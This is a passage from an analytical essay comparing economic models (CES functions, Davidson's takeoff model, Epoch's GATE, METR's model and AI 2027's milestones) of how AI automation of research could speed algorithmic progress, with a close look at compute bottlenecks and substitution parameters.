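
Over the period, these companies spent a growing share of their combined compute and labor budget on compute. If the model's input is compute, its price was falling, so companies were spending relatively more on something that was getting cheaper. This is evidence that compute and labor are substitutes, since companies would spend this way if compute could replace labor. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the price was rising, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies were then spending relatively more on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it, which is evidence that experiments and labor are complements.

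Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, though they note that the data are better for the one with compute. But controlling for the size of training runs completely changes that version's estimate, which shouldn't happen if the version were correct.

The paper always sets research compute, C, to a third of T, so the regression in the version with frontier experiments, which controls for T, also controls for all the variation in C. Relative prices can then explain only differences in staff numbers. An estimate near zero means that, for training runs of a given size, companies didn't have fewer staff when labor was more expensive relative to compute. That could have many causes, such as a rush to hire, so it is weak evidence on whether good researchers can make up for missing experiments. The paper acknowledges that it in effect assumes a constant number of frontier experiments,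 and that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of C to T has changed.

The level of the ratio matters less than whether it drifts. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute outside final training runs as on those runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume a ratio of one third, though the two calculations may define training differently. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year changes only the constant in the equation, but a ratio that drifts would bias σ. Denain and Wu have only one period for each company, which isn't enough to detect drift.

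The estimate of 2.58 is doubtful for a different reason. It implies that a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to labor leads companies to raise their ratio of compute spending to labor spending 38-fold. Companies also bought more compute because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them. A regression on prices attributes some of that growth to companies substituting compute for labor. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

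Their checks on the result are less reassuring than the paper suggests:

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

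The paper describes all of these as qualitatively similar. Yet calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it, which turns labor and compute from substitutes into mild complements. At σ = 0.89 and equal weights, the ceiling on what extra labor adds would be roughly 300x. With the data from 2020 onward, the standard error is too large for the estimate to rule out σ = 1 either.

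The value of σ probably depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, and the budgets of four companies probably can't settle this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

### Extrapolating to abundant AI labor

Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, thinks that economists' estimates of ρ are a poor guide to a company with millions of AI researchers. The underlying studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two. Deriving a ceiling from these estimates requires assuming that the same formula holds when labor grows by several orders of magnitude. Davidson notes that economists use the CES function largely because its mathematics is convenient.

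This objection also applies to a power law, which has to extrapolate just as far. But it means that the 5.7x ceiling results from the chosen formula as much as from the evidence about factories.

Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to give higher values of ρ. He cites a hypothesis from Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation for algorithmic progress. When a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the workers initially get in each other's way, but over the years the factory finds methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines. AI researchers who think very fast might adjust in days or weeks, but only if they can tell which new research methods work better, and finding that out might itself require experiments.

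Another objection is that the studies measure the effect of more workers, while AI could provide smarter and faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one rather than its median one. If a change within the range of human ability has such a large effect, a ceiling near 6x seems too low. In the CES function, though, greater ability raises the ceiling only if it lets researchers get more out of the same compute, and not if it just counts as more labor.

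After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson considers a maximum speedup below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, which would rule out most values of ρ below −0.2. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and he grants that a skeptic could accept a low maximum. Most of Forethought's interviewees expected that 900 times the labor would make overall progress no more than 10 times as fast.

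He adds that for this view to hold, a shortage of compute has to block every route to better AI. If large experiments are too expensive, researchers could work on the software that lets models use tools, or on fine-tuning, which needs little compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain why these routes might not last. Some have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs on the chips achieves 50 percent of its possible efficiency, labor can at most double it. When a model needs two processes and AI can speed up work on only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost. AI labor would then produce a spurt of progress that fades once the improvements that need little compute run out.

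### Learning more from each experiment

A more promising way around the ceiling is to make experiments smaller, which means raising x in the model with frontier experiments. If AI researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from runs a tenth of the size, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7x to 57x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed over their period, so their estimate of σ is not evidence about whether AI could raise x.

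Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small training runs, and that further research could improve these predictions. But scaling laws are most useful for predicting how a known method will behave in a larger run. A new method may show no benefit until the model is large enough. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so an experiment on the smaller models could have led researchers to drop it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which is a milder case of the same problem.

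Researchers could also choose their experiments better, spend longer designing each one, catch subtle errors before it starts, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better selection could matter a lot. Another argued that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Their estimates of the gain from better design ranged from 10 percent to 5x, and their estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranged from 5 percent to at least 10x.

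Davidson argues that algorithmic progress is itself a third source of extra experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The input assumed to be fixed in the argument for a ceiling would then grow. The reply is that a more efficient algorithm also makes the frontier model more capable. If experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, greater efficiency improves both but leaves the number of experiments unchanged. Davidson's point holds for research on models of a fixed capability, such as making an existing model cheaper to run.

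Even a perfectly chosen experiment takes time. Forethought's interviewees named running time as the constraint, which differs somewhat from a shortage of chips. More chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but it still has to wait when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Chan and colleagues note that final training runs can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

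### What the CES function predicts for budgets

If labor and compute are complements, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. A comment on Davidson's essay raised this as an objection to low values of σ. Under the CES function, the ratio of spending on compute to spending on labor changes in proportion to

(p_L/p_C)^(σ−1)

At σ = 0.7, if compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to labor, the ratio of compute spending to labor spending should fall to about a quarter of what it was. Instead, AI companies have spent more and more on compute. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and at most $2.9 billion on staff, since that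 figure includes its other costs.

Davidson found the comment persuasive as an objection to the simple CES function. He was also persuaded by the related point that compute has grown far more than labor without labor becoming a hard limit. This moved him further toward values of ρ above −0.2. Both points are much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown so quickly that a company has to spend much more on compute just to keep that number constant, so we would expect a rising compute budget if labor and compute are complements.

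Davidson believes that number has fallen over the past decade, rather than stayed constant, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute. If near-frontier experiments were a tight limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. Another comment disputes that the number has fallen for individual companies. A company that now spends $100 million on a model rather than $1 million could still put half of its training compute into 500 runs at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson isn't confident of his figure.

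Even if the number of experiments has stayed constant, the history may be compatible with a fairly low σ. Davidson estimates that labor in AI research has grown about a hundredfold in a decade, but only about tenfold after allowing for duplication and lower average quality. With equal initial weights and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold increase in labor would reduce the labor exponent from 0.5 to about 0.28. Compute would be a tighter constraint, but extra researchers would still be useful. Davidson considers this roughly realistic.

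He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range that includes the AI Futures Project's median of −0.15. He also thinks the choice within this range matters little until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The function with equal weights doesn't quite support that, since a thousandfold increase in labor gives 32x at ρ = 0 but about 10x at ρ = −0.2. The difference is small, though, for the labor multipliers that companies report today.

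### How to measure σ

Better evidence would require deliberately varying the inputs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers. If those with little compute do nearly as well, experiments are less of a constraint than the low estimates of σ imply. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would address the choice that reverses Whitfill and Wu's result. But a test at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

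Varying compute alone would show its current value but not how that value depends on labor. Cunningham and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers, some more compute and some more of both. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or falling back on their survey of research managers about doubling the inputs.

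The managers' answers would be enough to calculate ρ. Take the earlier case in which they expect 1.2x from twice the researchers, 1.4x from twice the compute and 2x from twice both. Adding up what the CES function predicts for the two separate doublings eliminates the weight a and leaves

1.2^ρ + 1.4^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

Zero always solves the equation, and the other solution is ρ ≈ −1.6. With that value, even unlimited researchers would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If the managers had answered 1.3x and 1.5x for the separate doublings, ρ would be about −0.2 and the limit would be about 10x. Raising two guesses by 0.1 each changes the result from a severe compute bottleneck to a mild one, and it is doubtful that managers can guess so precisely.

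Larger changes in labor would be more informative. With a labor exponent of 0.4, doubling labor multiplies the rate of progress by 1.30 at ρ = −0.2 and by 1.25 at ρ = −1, which are too close for any survey to tell apart. Ten times the labor multiplies it by 2.2 and 1.6. A company can test this by giving a team ten times as many AI agents while holding its experiment compute fixed, though it can't do the same with experienced researchers. To measure algorithmic progress, the trial would also have to check whether the improvements each team found still work in a frontier training run.

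## How Davidson's and Epoch's takeoff models count automated research tasks

Some forecasting models calculate the labor multiplier from the share of research tasks that AI can do, rather than taking it from a survey. This also lets them predict how the multiplier will grow as AI learns to do more. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) used this method to estimate the time between AI being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work and being able to automate all of it. METR's model of February 2026 uses a simpler version. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also counts tasks, but in the whole economy rather than in AI research, which makes a large difference to the conversion.

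### Crowding into the remaining tasks

Suppose AI research consists of many equally important tasks, from writing training code to deciding which experiment to run next, and every advance needs all of them in fixed proportions. A company's researchers spread their labor L evenly. If the full list of tasks counts as 1, each task gets L. AI then takes over a share f of the list and does those tasks so quickly that nobody waits for it. The researchers move to the remaining share, 1−f, where each task now gets

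L / (1−f)

The tasks that people still do limit the pace of research, so automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies effective labor by 1/(1−f). If AI takes over 50 percent of the tasks, the labor multiplier is 2. At 90 percent it is 10.

The multiplier becomes very sensitive to f as f approaches 1. Raising f from 50 to 55 percent increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.2, while raising f from 90 to 95 percent doubles it from 10 to 20. An error of a few percentage points in f therefore has little effect early in automation but can dominate the result when f is close to 1.

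The derivation doesn't determine whether this multiplier is serial or parallel. A researcher who keeps her own project and finishes it in half the time has a serial multiplier of 2. If she uses the free time to join a colleague's project instead, the multiplier is parallel, because the company has in effect gained staff, and duplicated work cancels some of the gain. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for serial labor, a serial multiplier of 10 makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast. If the multiplier is parallel and λ is 0.5, they improve only 1.9 times as fast.

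### Letting tasks partly replace one another

Fixed proportions are a strict assumption. When code is nearly free, for example, researchers can build a quick prototype of an idea instead of debating whether it would work. The usual way to allow for this is a CES function, applied to different tasks rather than to labor and compute. Suppose AI supplies n times as much labor to each automated task as people used to. With the original labor on each task set to 1, effective labor becomes

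(f · n^ρ + (1−f) · (1/(1−f))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, ρ describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. It is separate from the ρ for substitution between labor and experiment compute, and the two can have very different values.

If AI does just enough to keep pace with the people, n equals 1/(1−f) and effective labor is again 1/(1−f). If AI labor is unlimited and ρ is negative, the first term vanishes and effective labor reaches a ceiling of

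1 / (1−f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5, the exponent in the denominator is 3, so the ceiling is 8x when half the tasks are automated. People moving to the remaining tasks contribute a factor of 2, and the abundance of AI labor contributes a further factor of 4.

| Share of tasks automated | No substitution | Ceiling at ρ = −2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.65 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
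| 50% | 2x | 2.8x | 5.8x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 8x | 34x | 64x |
| 90% | 10x | 32x | 345x | 1,000x |

Getting close to these ceilings takes a great deal of AI labor. At ρ = −0.5 with half the tasks automated, the multiplier is 4.6x if each automated task gets ten times as much labor as each human task, and 6.6x if it gets a hundred times as much. At 90 percent automation, the same ratios give 68x and 277x.

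The share of automated tasks therefore doesn't determine the labor multiplier by itself. When 50 percent of tasks are automated, allowing substitution raises the multiplier by at most a factor of 4 in this table. At 90 percent, the factor is 100, so knowing ρ is about as important as knowing f when forecasting a highly automated AI company.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's 2023 model has three CES production functions, one each for software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. AI takes over tasks in all three, which leads to better algorithms, better chips and more money for training runs. These produce AI that can take over more tasks.

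Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. AI can take over a task only if some company has done a large enough training run to produce an AI that can do it, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it now. In his best-guess scenario, automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks requires a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and automating all of them requires 10^36. Research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than the rest.

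Davidson's best guess for the substitution parameter between tasks is ρ = −0.5, based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant. Automating half of research would then multiply research labor by 2 to 8. He expected companies to run very many AI researchers, which would put the multiplier well above 2. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, assumes that software research would quickly use about 10 percent of the world's computing power for running AI.

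Davidson used the report's parallel exponent λ, roughly 2/3, to work out what AI researchers would gain from thinking faster. At λ = 2/3, a thousand people working in parallel count as 1000^(2/3) = 100, while one researcher working a thousand times as fast counts as 1,000. Speed therefore gives a 10-fold advantage over the same number of hours from ordinary people. Multiplying this by 3 for not needing sleep or leisure and by 2 for better motivation gives a 60-fold advantage for fully capable AI researchers.

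Applying λ to the labor multipliers gives a rough progress multiplier. At 50 percent automation, 2x to 8x the labor makes progress 1.6 to 4 times as fast. At 90 percent, 10x to 1,000x the labor makes progress 4.6 to 100 times as fast. These figures are too high because they ignore experiments. Davidson's model assigns a fixed share of software research tasks to the chips that run experiments, and neither people nor AI can take over those tasks. Machines and equipment have the same role in hardware research, where his "wild guess" was that unlimited AI researchers without extra equipment would speed up progress about 100-fold. He didn't give a matching figure for software in the summary.

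Automating even a modest share of tasks matters in the model because AI labor grows so fast. The full report works through a simplified case in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. If a fraction f of tasks is automated, research input from AI grows at f times the growth rate of effective compute. With effective compute growing at 100 percent a year and human research input at 25 percent, AI adds more to research growth than hiring does once it performs more than a quarter of the tasks. Davidson thought the true threshold was nearer 35 percent, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

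The last step converts research effort into algorithmic efficiency. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. With λ at 2/3, this implies an idea difficulty β of about 0.53. This return falls steadily to zero as algorithms approach their physical limits, so a speedup fades sooner than it would if the return were constant.

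The most outdated part of Davidson's model is its deliberately conservative assumption that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, or improve about 1.3x a year. Most current measurements lie between 3x and 10x a year. The slow initial rate affects the timing of his results, but not the formula that converts f into a labor multiplier.

He also ranked parameters by their influence on how long AI would take to go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. The training compute needed for full automation ranked first, followed by the gap between partial and full automation, the parallel exponent, and the return to software research. The strength of the bottleneck from unautomated tasks ranked only sixth, although it can change the labor multiplier 100-fold at 90 percent automation. One likely reason is that the model passes through that stage quickly.

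### Epoch's GATE model

*GATE* simulates the world economy under an imaginary planner, who decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, other capital and research. As training runs grow, AI takes over a growing share of the economy's tasks, and human workers move to the remaining ones, as in the derivation above. A second setting keeps workers in their original occupations, which removes the gain from crowding them into the unautomated tasks. If tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions, there would then be no gain at all, because the unautomated tasks would still get the same labor.

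Research works differently. The growth rate of software efficiency depends on how many dollars the planner spends on software research:

(dS/dt)/S = θ · I^λ / S^β

Here, I is annual spending and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The equation has no term for the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI took over half of all software research and spending stayed the same, algorithms in the model would improve no faster. Automation affects research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more.

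This indirect effect is small. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up algorithmic progress by 10 percent, and doubling the speed of progress would take about 140 times the budget. (The paper's parameter table lists 0.0625 as the default, but its explanation and the value of θ both rest on 0.14.)

In a rough calculation with the other defaults, automating half of all tasks in the economy with AI raises effective labor by a factor of 2 to 5.8, where 5.8 is the maximum at the model's ρ of −0.65. Output scales with effective labor to the power of 0.65, so it rises by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1. Spending the same fraction of output on software research would then speed up algorithmic progress by 7 to 17 percent.

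The exponent is low mostly because it is hard to turn money into researchers. Epoch AI took an estimate of 0.4 for human labor, based on data from the chess program Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35, the assumed percentage rise in research labor from a one percent rise in spending. If we skip the multiplication by 0.35 and put the labor multiplier 1/(1−f) into the equation directly, the exponent is 0.4. Automating 50 percent of software research then makes algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes them improve 2.5 times as fast.

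Skipping the step seems reasonable for AI labor, because a company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips, whereas it has to find or train more human experts. Epoch AI argues that using spending as the input avoids tracking human and AI labor separately, and that total investment becomes a more relevant measure as research needs fewer people. But the equation leaves out that AI can increase the amount of research each dollar buys.

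Greenblatt raised a similar problem in *Comments from Ryan*, his review of the paper on Epoch AI's site. He couldn't tell how GATE accounted for faster and more capable AI speeding up research, and thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He also noted that GATE doesn't separate experiment compute from the compute for training and running AI. He thought it described how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did. GATE's strengths do lie there, which makes it the least useful of the three models for converting labor into algorithmic progress.

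Several other defaults in GATE differ from Davidson's. GATE starts with 10 percent of the economy's tasks already automated, while his model starts with less than 1 percent. Going from the start of significant automation to full automation takes about a million times as much effective compute in GATE, compared with 10,000 times in his model, so automation spreads more gradually. GATE's algorithmic efficiency initially improves about 2x a year, then grows more slowly as it approaches a maximum. The parameter table gives this maximum as 10,000 times the 2025 level, but the accompanying text gives it as 100,000 times.

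### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa wanted a model with fewer parameters than the AI Futures Model, which has 33. His has eight. METR's equation combines the simplest task formula with fixed exponents for labor and compute:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

Here L is human labor, C is compute, and α is the exponent on labor. With compute fixed, automating a share f of research multiplies the rate of progress by (1/(1−f))^α. Kwa assumes that the exponents on labor and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, with labor accounting for 12 to 35 percent of the total. This puts α between about 0.10 and 0.35, with a midpoint of about 0.21.

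| Share automated | Labor multiplier | Progress, lowest α | Progress, α = 0.21 | Progress, highest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.07x | 1.16x | 1.27x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.25x | 1.6x | 2.2x |

Under these assumptions, algorithms would probably improve less than twice as fast even if AI did nine tenths of the research. Kwa put the automated share at 25 to 50 percent in January 2026, which corresponds to a labor multiplier of 1.33 to 2. Algorithmic progress would then have been 3 to 27 percent faster than without AI.

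The result is low mainly because α is low. Kwa's exponent is an educated guess and applies to parallel labor, so the table's results depend mostly on one view of how much extra researchers help. If automation lets people finish their own projects sooner, a serial exponent is more appropriate. Greenblatt's serial exponent of 0.55 gives 1.5x and 3.5x instead of 1.16x and 1.6x.

Kwa ruled out substitution between tasks to be conservative, while the AI Futures Model allows a little (ρ = −2). This choice matters more as automation increases. With α still at 0.21 and the ceilings for ρ = −0.5, progress at 50 percent automation is at most 1.55 times as fast, instead of 1.16 times, and at 90 percent it is at most 4.3 times as fast, instead of 1.6 times.

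Despite the small multipliers, the model's median date for AI automating 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and has most of the weight in the equation, so research output rises quickly even when automation adds little. Kwa found that varying labor's share of the exponents barely changes the forecast, because automation makes labor grow quickly too. A model can therefore give a fairly stable date for automation without establishing how much a given labor multiplier speeds up progress.

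### The three models compared

The progress multipliers in this table hold experiment compute fixed where the model allows it. The Davidson multipliers leave out the limit that experiments place on progress. The GATE multipliers assume that AI automates the given share of the whole economy while research spending stays a constant fraction of output.

| | Davidson | *GATE* | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
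| Where AI takes over tasks | Software research, hardware research, wider economy | Wider economy | AI research |
| Substitution between tasks | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.65 | None |
| Input to algorithmic progress | Human and AI labor, experiment compute | Dollars spent | Labor and compute |
| Exponent on that input | About 2/3 on parallel labor | 0.14 on spending | 0.10–0.35 on labor, 0.52–0.88 on compute |
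| Idea difficulty β | About 0.53 (implied) | 0.32 | 0.3–1 |
| Initial algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | 2x a year | 5x a year |
| Progress multiplier at f = 0.5 | 1.6x–4x | 1.07x–1.17x | 1.07x–1.27x |
| Progress multiplier at f = 0.9 | 4.6x–100x | 1.2x–1.7x | 1.25x–2.2x |

The gap between Davidson and METR comes partly from substitution and partly from the exponent. Without substitution, Davidson's figures would be 1.6x and 4.6x, still well above METR's midpoints of 1.16x and 1.6x. Adjusting his figures for limited experiment compute would narrow the remaining gap somewhat, since METR's labor exponent already reflects that limit. GATE's similarity to METR is a coincidence, because GATE's low numbers come from the poor return on research spending and would be the same if AI could do no research.

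### When cheap tasks change the work

The main objection to all of these calculations is that research isn't a fixed list of tasks. People do more of whatever AI makes easier, like the researcher with her dashboards, and they take on new tasks such as checking its output. The share of work that AI does today may therefore be a poor estimate of f in the formula, which is a share of the work people would have done without AI.

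Suppose a team used to spend 40 percent of its time writing code. AI takes over all of it and writes ten times as much, because code now takes much less effort to produce. The people put all of their time into the other tasks. AI now does 80 percent of the team's work, measured by the hours people would have needed to do it, and 1/(1−f) would give a labor multiplier of 5. Using the original 40 percent gives only 1.7. The difference comes from extra code that the team didn't consider worth writing before.

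That code may still have some value, and the CES function can account for it. At ρ = −0.5, ten times as much code raises the multiplier from 1.7 to 2.9. So the models with substitution can handle people doing more of an existing task, provided the weights come from before automation. Davidson does this by fixing the weights at 2020 values.

New tasks, such as instructing and checking the AI, are harder to include because a list of tasks drawn up in advance won't contain them. If instructing and checking take a tenth of the time that the whole project used to take, the work left for people is 1−f+0.1. The multiplier then drops from 2 to 1.7 at 50 percent automation and from 10 to 5 at 90 percent, so the same overhead reduces the multiplier more when AI has taken over more of the original work. New tasks can also raise productivity, for example when cheap AI labor makes possible a line of research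 that no company could have staffed.

Davidson concedes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. His definition of automation partly addresses the problem, since it counts a task as automated only if organizations could profitably adapt their workflows to AI within a year. He also acknowledges that his model assumes people can switch tasks immediately. Epoch AI describes its task list as simple and static and leaves new tasks to later versions. Neither answer removes the objection, but both are reasonable for a first estimate when AI does a small share of the work.

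METR suggests ways of measuring f that partly avoid the problem. One is to ask employees for their parallel labor multiplier, set it equal to 1/(1−f), and solve for f. A multiplier of 4 gives an f of 75 percent, regardless of which tasks the employees do. If they answer accurately, this estimate already accounts for time spent on checking and the low value of marginal work.

But f is then no longer a count of tasks, and converting it back into a labor multiplier only reproduces the employees' number. The task model becomes useful when it predicts how f will change. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the curve's steepness is also a guess. Across his range of steepness values, raising f from 50 to 90 percent takes between 27 and about 10,000 times as much effective compute. At the model's initial growth rate of 13x a year, that would take between 1.3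 and 3.6 years.

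## How AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model compute progress multipliers

The AI Futures Project has published two methods for converting AI assistance into a rate of progress. For *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, it estimated the progress multiplier directly for four levels of AI capability. Its AI Futures Model, from December 2025, calculates the multiplier from how much AI adds to a company's coding labor and how good it is at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model gives much smaller speedups than *AI 2027* for AI that can do only part of the coding.

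### The milestones in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the pace of *AI 2027*, in which an imaginary company, OpenBrain, goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. A company's progress multiplier is 5 if its algorithms advance as far in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without any AI from after 2024. Compute grows little in either case. In the case without AI, researchers may still experiment on models and use them to generate training data, but people have to write the code and choose the experiments. Staff and chips follow trends projected without automation, so the multiplier doesn't change just because a company stops hiring people it no longer needs.

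The first milestone is a superhuman coder. Using 5 percent of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has researchers, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. People still decide what to try. A superhuman AI researcher does all of AI research as well as the best human, with the same advantage in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher, in log terms, as the best is above the median. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

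| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The times are medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. They are very uncertain about the later steps, and their 80 percent interval for the last human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

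### Where the 5x comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast. Research speeds up far less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and choose what to do next. To estimate the overall gain, they multiply five guesses:

| Effect of nearly free coding | Change in the speed of research |
|---|---|
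| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5x–3x |
| Running smaller experiments, or choosing work that needs little compute | 1.2x–2x |
| Catching bugs, stopping experiments early and using chips more fully | 1.2x–2x |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1x–1.5x |
| Blind spots shared by copies of the same AI | 0.8x–1x |

The largest gain comes from how companies divide their chips among teams. Today one team's experiments run while another team writes code, so if a company gave all its chips to one team, the chips would often sit idle. If coding took almost no time, giving the most important project five times as many chips could make it go about five times as fast, whereas today it might go 1.5 times as fast.

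The product of the five guesses is 5.8x, with a 90 percent interval of 3.4x to 10x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5x. The same method gives 417x for a superhuman AI researcher, which they reject as too high. They also calculate that, in Forethought's interviews, the five researchers' estimates for separate effects multiply to about 14x on average, while the researchers' direct estimates of the overall speedup average about 5x. The separate effects probably overlap, so multiplying them counts some gains twice, which is a reason to think that Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5x is also too high.

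### Where the 25x comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland use two other methods for the superhuman AI researcher. One starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast, so each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. Six AI safety researchers had told them that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their work to 60 percent of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40 percent for frontier companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22 percent for a thirtyfold cut. Progress is then 30 × 0.22 ≈ 7 times as fast. This implies an exponent of about 0.57 for serial labor, almost the same as Greenblatt's 0.55.

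They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. The 2.5 comes from their survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Davidson cites for a sixfold gain. The exact median was 6.25x, but they count only half of that gain in log terms because today's staff already include some of the best researchers. A final factor of roughly one half allows for the loss of diversity when all the researchers are copies of one AI. The product is 26x, with a 90 percent interval of 8x to 139x.

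The other method starts from the fivefold average in Forethought's interviews. The interviewees were estimating overall progress, so Kokotajlo and Lifland double the figure to get algorithmic progress, assuming that training compute contributes half. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for better researchers, which gives 24x after rounding.

They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. The methods agree partly because both use the same factor of 2.5. Like the first method, the second replaces a varied staff with copies of the best researcher, but it doesn't correct for the loss of diversity. With the first method's correction, it would give about 12x, closer to Forethought's median of 8x for full automation.

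The last two values depend on how much better researchers could become. In the survey of eight, the median guess was that choosing experiments accounts for 3.25x of the 6.25x. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so its multiplier is 3.25² ≈ 10 times as high, or 250x. The 2,000x for superintelligence is 8 times higher again, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as a rough estimate.

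### From multipliers to calendar time

To find how long each step takes, they divide the human-only time by a multiplier that grows along the way. If it stayed at 5 between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher, four years of human work would take 0.8 years. The simulation instead raises the multiplier exponentially from 5 to 25. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal part of the work, the time is

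(4/5) · (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years

The simulation gives a median of 0.3 years because it includes the chance that the step takes no time. For the next step, three professional forecasters expected one year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 0.3 years.

Exponential interpolation caused more trouble in the companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Between multipliers of 1 and 5, it gives 2.2x at the halfway point in log effective compute, when AI still can't do much of the coding by itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the code also had a bug in this interpolation. The bug accounts for half of the difference between the old early speedups and the new, lower ones, and the optimistic curve accounts for the rest.

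The companion forecast's second error was to treat a lasting progress multiplier of 2 as a lasting doubling of the growth rate, which ignores that ideas become harder to find. Lifland gives an extreme example in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An AI that multiplies research speed by a million would still make little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits. The multiplier compares work with and without AI at the same moment, so it can't be used to compare progress at two different times. The steps between milestones avoid this error because the human-only times already include the growing difficulty.

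In the new model, correcting the early speedups and adding the missing diminishing returns moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later. Including experiment compute, which the old forecast left out, moved it about another year later.

### The equations of the AI Futures Model

The new model separates coding, which includes setting up and monitoring experiments, from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Thomas Kwa, who also wrote METR's simpler model, summarized the new model's equations in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The calculation has five steps.

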